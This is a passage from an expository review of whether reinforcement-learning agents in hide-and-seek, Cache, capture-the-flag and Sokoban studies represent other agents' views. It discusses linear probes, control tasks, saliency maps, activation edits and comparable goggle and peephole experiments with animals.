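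A harder problem comes from the reward. The network computes its estimate for each move as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′).

Here s is the situation, a is a move, A(s, a) is that move's rating, and the maximum is the highest rating of any move. The last two terms cancel for the best move, so V(s) is the reward the agent expects if it plays as well as it can. This is large and positive when the food is safe and slightly below zero when it is not. In this game, "the dominant can see the food" and "the food is not worth eating" are true in exactly the same cases. A network that plays well has to represent the food's worth somewhere before its output, and a probe for F will detect it there. If the reward had depended on a coloured light instead of the dominant's view, a probe in the late layers could have predicted the light's colour just as well.

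Labash and colleagues did not give their agent a label for F, and its network, unlike the one in Petran and Edelkamp's food game, has no component built to predict the rival. But the sign of its reward depended on F, so their result is closest to those of the hiders with a visibility reward.

Adding a second kind of food that is worth nothing, whether or not the dominant sees it, could separate what the dominant sees from what the food is worth. A probe trained on the valuable food could then be tested on the worthless food. If it still distinguished seen food from unseen food, the network would be encoding something about the dominant's view beyond the food's value. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent has no reason to work out what the dominant sees when it doesn't affect the agent's reward.

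### "Level 0" perspective taking

Labash and colleagues call their agents' ability "level 0", which they define as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". They hesitate to call it level 1 because children and chimpanzees pass level-1 tasks without training on them, whereas these agents needed thousands of episodes of the same task. They do not claim that the agents reconstruct the scene from the dominant's position, which would be level 2.

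They also consider the objection that the agent learned a coordinate transformation rather than "true perspective taking". They reply that similar transformations in the mammalian brain probably support basic perspective taking in animals too. The reply is reasonable for this game, since F is a geometric fact and any correct method of finding it has to combine the same positions and heading. The objection is stronger if it means that the agent learned a rule that works only here. Hare and colleagues could hide food behind a barrier, but the grid has no barriers, so the agent never had a chance to learn that an obstacle blocks the dominant's view, and it may well treat food behind a wall as seen.

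*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tasks based on a more demanding version of the game. Two treats of different sizes go into boxes, which may then change places while something blocks the opponent's vision. The opponent claims the box where it believes the larger treat is, and the player must choose the best remaining box. Networks trained on examples of the correct choice scored above 95% on the kinds of task seen in training but did poorly on new ones.

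In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda tested which part of the problem caused the difficulty. They built a solver from hand-written rules, which made no mistakes, and replaced one component at a time with a small network. The network that located treats for the player generalised well from simple tasks to harder ones, but the one that tracked when the opponent could see generalised worst. After training on simpler tasks, solvers with the second network chose correctly in only 40% to 52% of the hardest tasks, compared with 20% for guessing. These tasks include opponents with false beliefs about where a treat is.

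The training tasks may not have required an accurate record of what the opponent could see. For instance, when the opponent always knows where both treats are, the player can do just as well with a component that always outputs "it can see." Michelson and colleagues also tried using the same weights for the player's own reasoning and its simulation of the opponent's, so that what it learned about its own seeing and believing could carry over to the opponent. This didn't consistently improve performance on new tasks.

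## Recurrent agents and things out of view

A hider that turns to run usually loses sight of the seeker. If it faces a blank wall, the image is the same whether the seeker is right behind it or on the far side of the arena. A network without memory therefore has the same activations and action probabilities in both cases, however long it trains.

A recurrent network combines each new observation, o, with the state it carried over from the step before:

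hₜ = g(oₜ, hₜ₋₁).

The previous state depended on the observation before that, and so on, so hₜ can reflect anything the agent has seen since the episode began. The limit on what a probe can find becomes

I(Hₜ; hₜ) ≤ I(Hₜ; o₁, o₂, …, oₜ),

where the o's include any record of its own actions that the network receives. This matters most for a hider that runs away. In the earlier example of a fleeing hider, a perfect reading of each frame gave the right answer for H just 54.6% of the time. A hider that kept perfect track of the seeker and the obstacles could correct every error.

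Many recurrent layers use gates to decide what to keep. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, each activation follows the rule

hₜ = (1 − z)hₜ₋₁ + zc,

where c is a new value computed from the current input and the previous state, and z is a gate between 0 and 1. If z stays at 0.05, about 36% of the old value survives 20 steps. If z is 0, all of it does. The network computes z afresh at every step, and training determines when the gate opens.

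The network has to store the seeker's last position and update it as both agents move. When the hider turns 90 degrees to the right, a seeker that was straight ahead is now on its left. The seeker also moves at 1.5 units per second, so it could be anywhere within 3 units of its last known position after two seconds and within 7.5 units after five, an area that can cover most of a 14-by-14 arena. To work out H, the network also needs the seeker's heading and the obstacles between the two agents. This is easier when the seeker has already spotted the hider, because it then keeps following it. If the seeker was facing the hider when the hider turned away, H probably remains true until the hider gets behind something.

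### Cache, a game of hiding objects

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, studied memory in agents that play Cache, a variant of hide-and-seek inspired by the behaviour of young ravens. The hider hides an object (a loaf of bread, a cup, a knife, a plunger or a tomato) instead of itself, and the seeker then looks for it. The game has five stages and takes place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of nearly photorealistic rooms where agents can pick things up and open drawers and cupboards.

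| Stage | What happens | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and mapping | The hider explores the room and builds a map of it | 200 |
| Perspective simulation | The hider chooses a place to stand, using the map | One choice |
| Object hiding | From there, it picks a spot in its view and whether to put the object on top of, inside or behind something | 15 |
| Object manipulation | It moves the object to that spot | 50 |
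| Seeking | The seeker starts where the hider began and searches for the object | 500 |

The hider never has to avoid being seen, so H plays no part in the game. The outcome depends on whether the object will be visible from the places the seeker visits.

After 4.5 million episodes, the hider was about as good as people at hiding objects in the rooms it had trained in. Human seekers found 77% of its objects there and 80% of those hidden by other people. With roughly 200 searches of each kind, chance could easily explain the difference. In new rooms, people found 90% of the hider's objects.

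The network produces two kinds of features. Its convolutional layers turn each image into single-image features, which depend only on that image. Its recurrent layers, a GRU followed by an LSTM with 512 units, combine these with the previous state, the last action and the identity of the object to produce recurrent features. Weihs and colleagues call the two kinds static and dynamic image representations.

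Winning and losing did not provide enough of a signal to train the image layers well, so the researchers added tasks such as predicting the next image from the current image and an action. They also used the simulator's knowledge of the room to train the seeker at every step, encouraging it to announce that it had found the object when the object was in view and discouraging it otherwise. The seeker's ability to recognise a visible object is therefore not emergent.

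### A seeker simulated inside the hider

Weihs and colleagues saw little evidence that standard recurrent networks could do the "if-then" reasoning that perspective taking requires, so they built a module for it into the hider.

1. While exploring, the hider stores features of what it sees in a map, with a separate entry for each position and heading it has visited.
2. The module rates every location on the map. For each one, it estimates the probability and quality of 295 possible outcomes of trying to hide the object there. These cover three ways of placing the object in 49 parts of the view, either standing or crouching, plus failure.
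3. It takes the five best-rated locations and five random ones, and samples three outcomes for each. This gives 30 hypothetical hiding places.
4. For each hiding place, it alters the map to represent the room with the object hidden there.
5. A simulated seeker, itself a small recurrent network, searches the altered map 50 times. It receives pieces of the map as its observations, not images.
6. The module averages the number of steps these searches take, which gives each location a score, μ.
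7. The hider picks one of the ten locations at random, with probability proportional to e^(0.04μ). It is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to pick a location where the search takes 25 steps longer.

After each real game, the simulated seeker follows the real seeker's route through the map and is trained to match the real seeker's action probabilities at each step. It also learns to predict whether each action would have succeeded, using correct answers from the simulator. One of those actions is announcing the object, which succeeds only if the object is close enough and in view.

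The hider's designers gave it a component for simulating the seeker and trained that component on labels for what the seeker could see, so the hider's success is not evidence that perspective taking emerges from playing the game. The map also makes the task easier. It stores what the hider saw when it stood in the places the simulated seeker visits, so the hider can look up most of each view and only has to work out how the hidden object changes it.

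### What the recurrent features contain

Weihs and colleagues probed the recurrent features in experiments separate from this module. They borrowed ideas from studies of infants and fitted logistic regressions to test what the features contained. They compared the recurrent features with several alternatives, including features from the same network with random weights, single-image features, and features from an agent trained only to find objects. Another alternative joined the single-image features of the last four frames, which amounts to a short memory of fixed length.

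In the first test, the hider moved an object until it was either inside or behind a container. A probe on the recurrent features distinguished the two cases with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the next-best method. The rooms, objects, containers and tables in the test had not appeared in the probe's training data. An object has to travel further forward to end up behind a container than inside it, so the researchers also tested a count of forward movements alone, which did worse than the recurrent features.

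The second test is closer to tracking a seeker. An object passed behind a row of books, and while it was completely hidden, the probe had to predict whether it was in a given part of the picture. Accuracy was 64%, against 59.6% for the next-best method and 50% for guessing, so the network retained some information about the hidden object's position, but not much. In the containment test, and apparently in this one, the agent moved the object with its own hand, and the network received each hand movement as an input. That may have helped the network track the object, and a hider would lack this help because a seeker moves by itself.

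In the third test, the agent turned on the spot in steps of 90 degrees, and the probe had to compare the amount of free space in the last two views. It was right 84.92% of the time. The task requires little memory, and some of the four-frame comparisons did nearly as well. As Weihs and colleagues point out, a probe can estimate the free space in each of the two frames and subtract one estimate from the other.

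In the last experiment, the researchers measured behaviour as well as activations. When the seeker was about to announce that it had found the object, they made it turn left or right instead, and removed the object. The seeker then chose its next four actions itself. For comparison, they replayed the episode with the same actions up to the forced turn but with the object invisible throughout. Using a probe, they could decode from the recurrent features whether the seeker had seen the object. The seeker was also slightly more likely to turn back towards the object's former position if it had seen the object, with a log-odds difference of 0.08 and a margin of error of 0.02. If the comparison seeker turned back 50% of the time, a seeker that had seen the object would turn back 52% of the time.

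The effect is small, but it is good evidence that the seeker acted on memory, because the two runs differed only in what the seeker had seen earlier. Researchers could adapt the design to test whether a recurrent hider remembers H. They would replay an episode with the seeker facing the other way just before the hider turns its back, and keep every later image identical. Any difference in the hider's later actions would have to come from its memory of the seeker's heading.

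### From simulated rooms to photographs

Weihs and colleagues also tested whether the single-image features carried over to real photographs. They froze the image layers and trained a new network on top of them for each of three tasks: assigning a photograph to one of 397 types of scene, such as a beach or a sauna; estimating how far away each point in an indoor scene was; and marking the surfaces a person could walk on. They compared the Cache features with features learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million hand-labelled photographs, and with features from networks trained in AI2-THOR on other tasks.

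| Source of the features | Scene classification: accuracy | Depth: relative error (lower is better) | Walkable surfaces: overlap with the correct area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 19.58% | 0.311 | 0.523 |
| Reconstructing simulated images | 9.23% | 0.408 | 0.366 |
| Finding objects in simulated rooms | 6.31% | 0.377 | 0.408 |
| Classifying objects in simulated images | 2.34% | 0.390 | 0.317 |
| ImageNet photographs | 41.1% | 0.270 | 0.605 |

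Cache features classified scenes less than half as well as ImageNet features but came much closer to them on depth and walkable surfaces. This is a good result for a network that had seen only simulated kitchens and living rooms. On simulated images, Cache features matched ImageNet features on four tasks and beat them on two.

The object-classification network trained on the same images as the Cache agent, so the images alone can't explain why the Cache features did better. But hiding and seeking may not explain it either. The object-finding agent also did worse, but it lacked the Cache agent's extra image-prediction tasks and trained for only 150,000 episodes, so those tasks or the longer training could account for much of the gap. The tests on photographs measured knowledge of rooms and surfaces, so they provide no evidence about whether the network represented what another agent could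 see.

### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. The agents received first-person images of 84 by 84 pixels and played about 450,000 five-minute games on maps that changed from game to game. Each agent had a separate memory and two recurrent layers, one updated at every step and the other less often. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

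To find out what the agents' recurrent states contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions about the game and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They took the answers to the resulting 200 questions from the game engine. For each question, they trained a logistic regression probe on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on games it had not been trained on. They measured success by the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, however rare the "yes" cases are.

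The agents' states contained a wide range of information. For example, the probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on these agents and 70% on a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. Agents learned about the bases and picking up the flag before they learned about tagging or their teammate's situation.

Several of the facts concerned other players. One was the answer to "Did I see my teammate recently?", which is the equivalent of S for a teammate, with memory added. Another was whether a teammate was holding the flag, and the researchers found a single unit that was active when this was true. This information was spread across many units after 45,000 games and concentrated in one by about 200,000. They found a similar unit for whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a shorter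 account of the work, also describes a plot of the agents' activations coloured by the game situation, including which teammates and opponents were in view. Activations from the same kind of situation formed clusters.

The units for flag holders are weaker evidence of memory than they first appear, because the game shows the flags' status on screen. Jaderberg and colleagues examined which parts of the image affected the unit for an opponent holding a flag. It responded to the opponent carrying the flag and, once that opponent had been tagged and the flag returned, to the on-screen display. So an agent could find out who had the flag without keeping track of any player.

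The facts about flags also affected the agents' rewards, which depended on events such as a teammate or an opponent picking one up. No reward depended directly on who could see whom, so the information about having seen a teammate is a better example of an emergent representation, but it concerns only the agent's own view. The two accounts describe no facts about whether an opponent could see the agent, although knowing this would often help an agent sneak into an enemy base.

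### Foraging among predators

The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* had a more immediate reason to keep track of other agents' views, because predators chased them when there was a clear line of sight. The agents searched for food and water in a world of 96 by 96 squares and saw only the 9-by-11 area around them. The main agent had a recurrent layer of 512 units.

The researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position from this layer. The decoders could recover its position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, more accurately than a simple baseline. A single decoder worked across many maps. Decoders for position relative to the agent's body did no better than chance.

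This information about position came from a second training objective, which the researchers had added to make the network report its position relative to the start. When they removed it, decoding fell to chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Learning to find food and avoid predators was evidently not enough to make the network encode its position in a form that a linear decoder could read.

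The predictions of future positions are also weaker evidence of planning than the time span suggests. The baseline was the average distance the agent moved over the same period, which is roughly the error from assuming it stayed still. A decoder could beat this baseline even if the network did not represent a destination, by detecting which way the agent was travelling or by exploiting its habit of returning to the starting point.

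The study did not report decoding anything about predators. The researchers recorded the distance to the nearest predator and whether one was on screen, so they had labels for S, but they used them to study behaviour. Agents were less likely to return to food patches where they had met more predators. The effect was small, with a coefficient of −0.09 compared with 0.53 for the number of cows, the agents' food, seen at the patch. This suggests that the agents retained something about how dangerous different places were, but it does not show that they knew where a predator was after it had gone out of view, or whether it could see them.

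### Another agent's view, or only something hidden

The results differ in what the network represented and in whether its designers trained it to do so.

| Result | What the network represented | Did training target it directly? | Another agent's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache: simulated seeker | What the seeker would see and do | Yes | Yes |
| Cache: probes of recurrent features | Hidden objects, containers and free space | No | No |
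| Capture the flag | Flags, and whether the agent had seen its teammate | Flags only, through the reward | No |
| Foraging | The agent's own position | Yes | No |

The only result about another agent's view comes from a module that researchers designed and trained for that purpose. The other results make it plausible that a recurrent hider could remember a seeker it no longer sees, but this would be only part of H. A tomato behind a row of books has only a position that matters to the game, whereas a seeker behind a wall also has a heading, which can change while the seeker is out of view. The recurrent agents in Overcooked encoded their partner's speed, which is a hidden fact about another agent but not about what that agent can see.

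## What a successful probe does and does not prove

A linear probe recovered H with about 95% accuracy for three of the 2019 hiders. Concluding that those hiders model the seeker's perspective requires four further claims: that training put the information into the network, that the information is H and not something correlated with H, that the hider's actions depend on it, and that it represents what the seeker sees and not just how bodies and walls are arranged. Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true.

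### Whether training put the information there

The untrained networks of Chen and colleagues scored between 60.00% and 71.17% on H, but some of this may be guesswork. The untrained basic hider's 64.42% could mean that one answer was right in 64% of the frames and the probe did no better than always giving that answer, or that the frames were evenly split and the probe found a good deal of information in the network.

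Suppose H was true in 840 of the 1,200 test frames. The trained basic hider's score of 75.17% is 902 correct answers, which could come from very different probes. Balanced accuracy, which gives H and not-H frames equal weight, distinguishes these probes.

| Probe | Correct on 840 H frames | Correct on 360 not-H frames | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "seen" | 840 | 0 | 70.0% | 50.0% |
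| Usually answers "seen" | 812 | 90 | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| Equally good on both | 631 | 271 | 75.2% | 75.2% |

Imbalance threatens the 95% results less. A probe with that accuracy makes 60 mistakes in 1,200 frames. If H was true in 70% of the frames, its balanced accuracy is at least 91.7%, even if every mistake falls on a not-H frame. If H was true in 90% of the frames, the minimum drops to 75%.

The balance of H and not-H frames probably also differed between variants, since the untrained networks' scores suggest that each variant supplied its own frames. Giving every network, trained or untrained, the same set of images, half H and half not H, would remove both problems.

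The probe is also a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learned in its own training rather than from what the agent represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In their real task, probes used a language model's activations to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

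A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was hardly better at grammar but much better at memorising. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0.

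Applying this to a hider requires labels that depend on something that recurs. Frames seldom repeat the way words do, so if every frame had its own random label, even a powerful probe could only guess on held-out frames. On a fixed map, a researcher could divide the 14-by-14 arena into 196 squares and give a random label to each combination of the hider's square and rough heading. A probe that did well on these labels would be recognising places and memorising the answers.

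*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes another control that would suit hiders. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a language model's internal state would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link to success. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on shuffled labels. The equivalent for a hider is to shuffle H among frames from the same square and heading. If probes trained on the real labels still did better, that would show that the network encodes more than which places are exposed.

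*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on random word labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. A network that makes individual words easy to recognise will help any probe to memorise them. Similarly, a high score on the location control might only show that the hider's network encodes location well. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends it.

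Chen and colleagues report no control task, but their untrained baselines partly guard against memorisation by the probe. A linear probe has the same number of weights whether or not the network has been trained, so memorisation alone is unlikely to explain gains of 24 to 30 points.

### Whether the information is H

Even if training produced the information, the information may be about something that usually accompanies H. The earlier calculation showed that a probe can score 89% just by detecting the seeker when the two agents usually face each other. A probe that had in effect learned S would fail on frames where the seeker is in view but looking elsewhere.

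In the same calculation, such frames were only 5.4% of the total, or about 65 in a test set of 1,200. Ordinary play may produce too few of them, but researchers can generate as many as they want with the game engine.

It can also produce pairs of scenes that differ in one respect. Suppose the seeker is in view and facing the hider, and a researcher makes one of the changes below. The last three columns show what should happen to a probe's output if the probe depends on something other than H.

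| Change to the scene | H | Probe tracks the seeker's presence | Probe tracks the seeker's size in the image | Probe tracks the hider's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seeker turns its back | Becomes false | No change | Little change | No change |
| The seeker moves further away, still facing the hider | Stays true | No change | May change | No change |
| The whole scene is mirrored | Stays true | No change | No change | May change |

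A probe that tracks H should change its output when the seeker turns its back and keep it the same in the other two cases. Running the original probe on these scenes first, without retraining it, tests whether the 95% result reflected H. If the original probe fails, training a new one on the rearranged scenes would test whether the network encodes H in a different direction.

Some evidence suggests that hiders may neglect the seeker's heading. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) describes simulated prey that receive a list of measurements instead of images. The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output, and found that the nearest predator's relative position had the strongest effect on how the prey turned. They also hid individual inputs, retrained the prey and tested them on 20 random seeds. Relative position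 was critical for the prey's coordination, but orientation was not. However, retraining shows what information a policy needs in order to learn a behaviour, which may differ from what an existing network uses.

### What saliency maps can show

The hider that most often stayed behind the seeker had the lowest probe accuracy for H, so its behaviour isn't evidence that it uses what the probe finds. A quick way to start looking for what a hider does use is to make a saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's scores for the possible actions change, and repeats this across the image.

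For a hider, the map would show whether the part of the image containing the seeker affects the choice of action, but not why. One would expect a bright patch over the seeker whether the hider responds to the seeker's heading, presence or size.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

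Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, they tested the popular idea that agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall of bricks. A trained agent's saliency map was bright over a gap, which seemed to support the idea, but the bright patch did not reliably follow the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways.

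Their test with Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, is closer to hide-and-seek. Enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the saliency map, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, however, brightness had no consistent relation to distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. In another test, altering the displayed score made the agent play worse but hardly changed the map, which is supposed to explain the agent's behaviour.

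Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Part of the problem is that blurring produces images that could never occur in the game, and a network may respond to such images unpredictably. Turning the seeker around in the game engine avoids this, because the result is an ordinary frame.

### Editing the network's activations

Changing the scene shows what a hider responds to, but not which activations are responsible. A causal intervention can test whether particular activations are responsible, and a linear probe suggests where to intervene because its weights form a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of those weights to the activations raises the probe's output, and subtracting one lowers it. If a hider uses the information that the probe for H detects, raising the output should make the hider behave as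 it does when the seeker has spotted it.

The clearest success with this method in a reinforcement-learning agent comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For every square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe had only 160 weights and did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board, which suggests that the network had already done most of the computation needed for these predictions.

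The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To change its plan, they edited its activations, adding the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

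| Layer | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, so a change in behaviour after an edit proves little unless it is compared with the effect of random edits. Bush and colleagues also probed saved copies of the network from the first part of training, and found that the planning information became easier to read at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. Probing saved copies of a hider could show whether H becomes readable as the hider's survival improves.

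Other results show how far apart decoding and use can be. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network on harder levels. They made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's output to a chosen value, α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

Here h is the list of activations, p is the list of probe weights, and h·p is the probe's output. Suppose there are two activations, h = (1, 0), with p = (3, 4) and α = 8. The output starts at 3. The formula adds 0.2 × (3, 4), giving activations of (1.6, 0.8) and an output of 8.

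The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit along its direction changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
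| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing along its direction rarely changed what the agent did. This doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information, because Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations for only one square at a time. They suggest that contradictory information about other squares may have weakened the effect.

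A researcher's blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes the experiment closest in subject to hide-and-seek. Two agents start at one end of a small grid and have to reach separate goals, each through one of three corridors. Each knows only its own goal, and they lose reward if they collide. The researcher trained a probe on one agent's activations to predict which corridor its partner would choose. The probe's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

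The researcher then added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's activations during play. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions but did not change its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, and its effect was 1.35 times as large. The researcher's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal is not the one later parts of the network use.

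The probe may also have detected something simpler than intent, since the partner's position after five steps on a 9-by-7 grid may already reveal its destination. The researcher adds that both agents had the same weights, so apparent information about the partner could be a by-product of how the network represents its own goals.

An intervention on H would have to avoid changing S as well. Because the two facts usually go together, the probe directions for H and S probably overlap. Raising H might then make the hider run because its network registers a seeker, not because it registers being seen. If w is the direction for H and s the direction for S, a researcher can remove the overlap by using

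w′ = w − (w·s / s·s) × s.

Adding w′ raises the output of the probe for H and leaves the output of the probe for S unchanged. In a convincing test, the seeker would start in view but facing away, and the experimenters would predict each hider's response in advance. For example, the faster hider with the visibility reward should stop approaching and retreat. Adding random vectors of the same length should not have this effect.

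As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a hider trained from images, or a replication of the 2019 experiment. The hide-and-seek task in *GUIDE* (2024) trains a seeker against a scripted hider and gives the seeker an overhead view of the areas it has explored. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes interpretability work on such systems as "anecdotal".

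Interventions may also be rarer because they are harder to get right. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether it planned, without showing them the findings of Bush and colleagues. Their best system rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. It did better on probing than on interventions, because the agents usually found suitable concepts to decode but struggled to use them to steer the network.

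### Seeing, or rules about heads and barriers

Even if an intervention showed that a hider's movements depend on a direction that tracks H, it would be unclear whether the network represented the seeker as seeing anything. Researchers who study animals have argued over the same inference since the 1990s.

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) cite Cecilia Heyes, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk among those who concluded that nonhuman primates do not understand others' psychological states. On this view, an animal can predict what others will do just from past experience of their observable behaviour. A subordinate chimpanzee that avoids food in front of a dominant one might be following a rule such as "if its head points at the food and nothing is in between, it will take the food". Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, explain why sceptics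 call this a "logical problem". In most experiments, the animal can see where its competitor's head is pointing, so tracking the head and tracking what the competitor sees lead to the same behaviour.

The problem is even harder to avoid with hiders because H is defined by such a rule, so no amount of ordinary play could show that a network represents more than the rule.

*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes an experiment that Heyes proposed to separate the two explanations. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets another chimpanzee wearing one of the pairs. The wearer's head and the surroundings give no clue about what the wearer can see, so the first chimpanzee has to rely on its own experience of the goggles.

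Versions of this test have produced mixed results. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. Infants of 18 months were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze if they had worn a similar blindfold that they could see through. In *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015), chimpanzees' own experience of a mask did not affect whether they followed the gaze of a person wearing it. But when they stole food, they preferred the food under a lid that was opaque from the experimenter's side, even though the lids looked equally opaque to them.

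In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tracked apes' eyes as they watched a video of a person standing behind a barrier while somebody else moved an object. One group of apes had learned that the barrier was see-through from close up, and another that it was opaque at any distance. The second group looked more often towards the place where the person would go if that person hadn't seen the object move. Both groups watched the same video, so a rule about the behaviour in it couldn't explain the difference. Even so, Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019) quotes Kano as planning to test further explanations that don't involve theory of mind.

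Bugnyar and colleagues tested ravens with peepholes instead of goggles. The ravens hid food more quickly, and returned less often to improve the hiding place, when another raven could watch through a window. Each bird then learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person had hidden in the next room. In the final test, the windows were closed, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room played the sounds of another raven. The nine ravens finished hiding their food faster and returned to it less often than when they were unobserved with the peepholes closed. No competitor was in sight, so they could not have been tracking another bird's head.

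The ravens did worse on the geometry. Only part of the room was visible through the peephole, but as a group they did not significantly prefer to hide items in the part that was out of view. They hid an average of 1.78 items in view and 2.78 out of view. A hider that encoded H would have the opposite strengths, because it would be sensitive to angles and barriers but might not be able to apply its own experience to the seeker.

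Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 dogs with two tunnels, one with a transparent screen and one with an opaque screen. In one experiment, most of the dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through, but they followed a person's gaze just as readily when the screen blocked her view. In another experiment, the dogs showed no preference for stealing food that she couldn't see. However, they could usually steal the food from both places in turn, so they may have had little reason to choose carefully.

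Passing the test doesn't settle the dispute either. The philosopher Robert Lurz has argued that an animal might learn from the goggles only whether it has a clear line to objects, and then expect others to act on the same kind of line. Bugnyar and colleagues reply with the psychologist Andrew Whiten's criterion that an animal represents a mental state if it groups many different causes and effects under one internal code and can use that code in new situations. They argue that their ravens meet this criterion, because an open window and an open peephole look different but had the same effect on two separate behaviours.

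Whiten's criterion is easier to apply to networks because researchers can examine their internal code. To meet it, a single direction in a hider's activations should respond to every way the seeker can lose sight of the hider, and editing that direction should change several kinds of behaviour. In the 2019 game, though, a seeker visible in the image could fail to see the hider only by facing the wrong way, so a code for whether the seeker sees the hider would be identical to a code for the seeker's heading.

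A version of the goggles test could show whether a hider uses its own experience to judge what a seeker can see. Suppose a hider first plays alone and can pick up red or blue visors. The red visor has no effect, but the blue one turns the hider's image black. The hider then meets seekers wearing these visors, and the blue one blinds them too. If the hider applied its own experience to the seekers, it would treat the blinded ones as less dangerous from the first encounter, before it could learn the difference from rewards. It would instead keep further away from them if it had learned only to avoid anything blue.

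## New opponents, physical robots, real scenes and pretrained models

In the visor test, a hider meets a seeker unlike any it trained against. Each of the 2019 hiders played its test games under the conditions it had trained in, so none faced such a seeker. What their networks encode about H might not carry over to a new opponent, a physical robot or real images. Almost all the evidence about each of these changes comes from other agents.

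### New opponents

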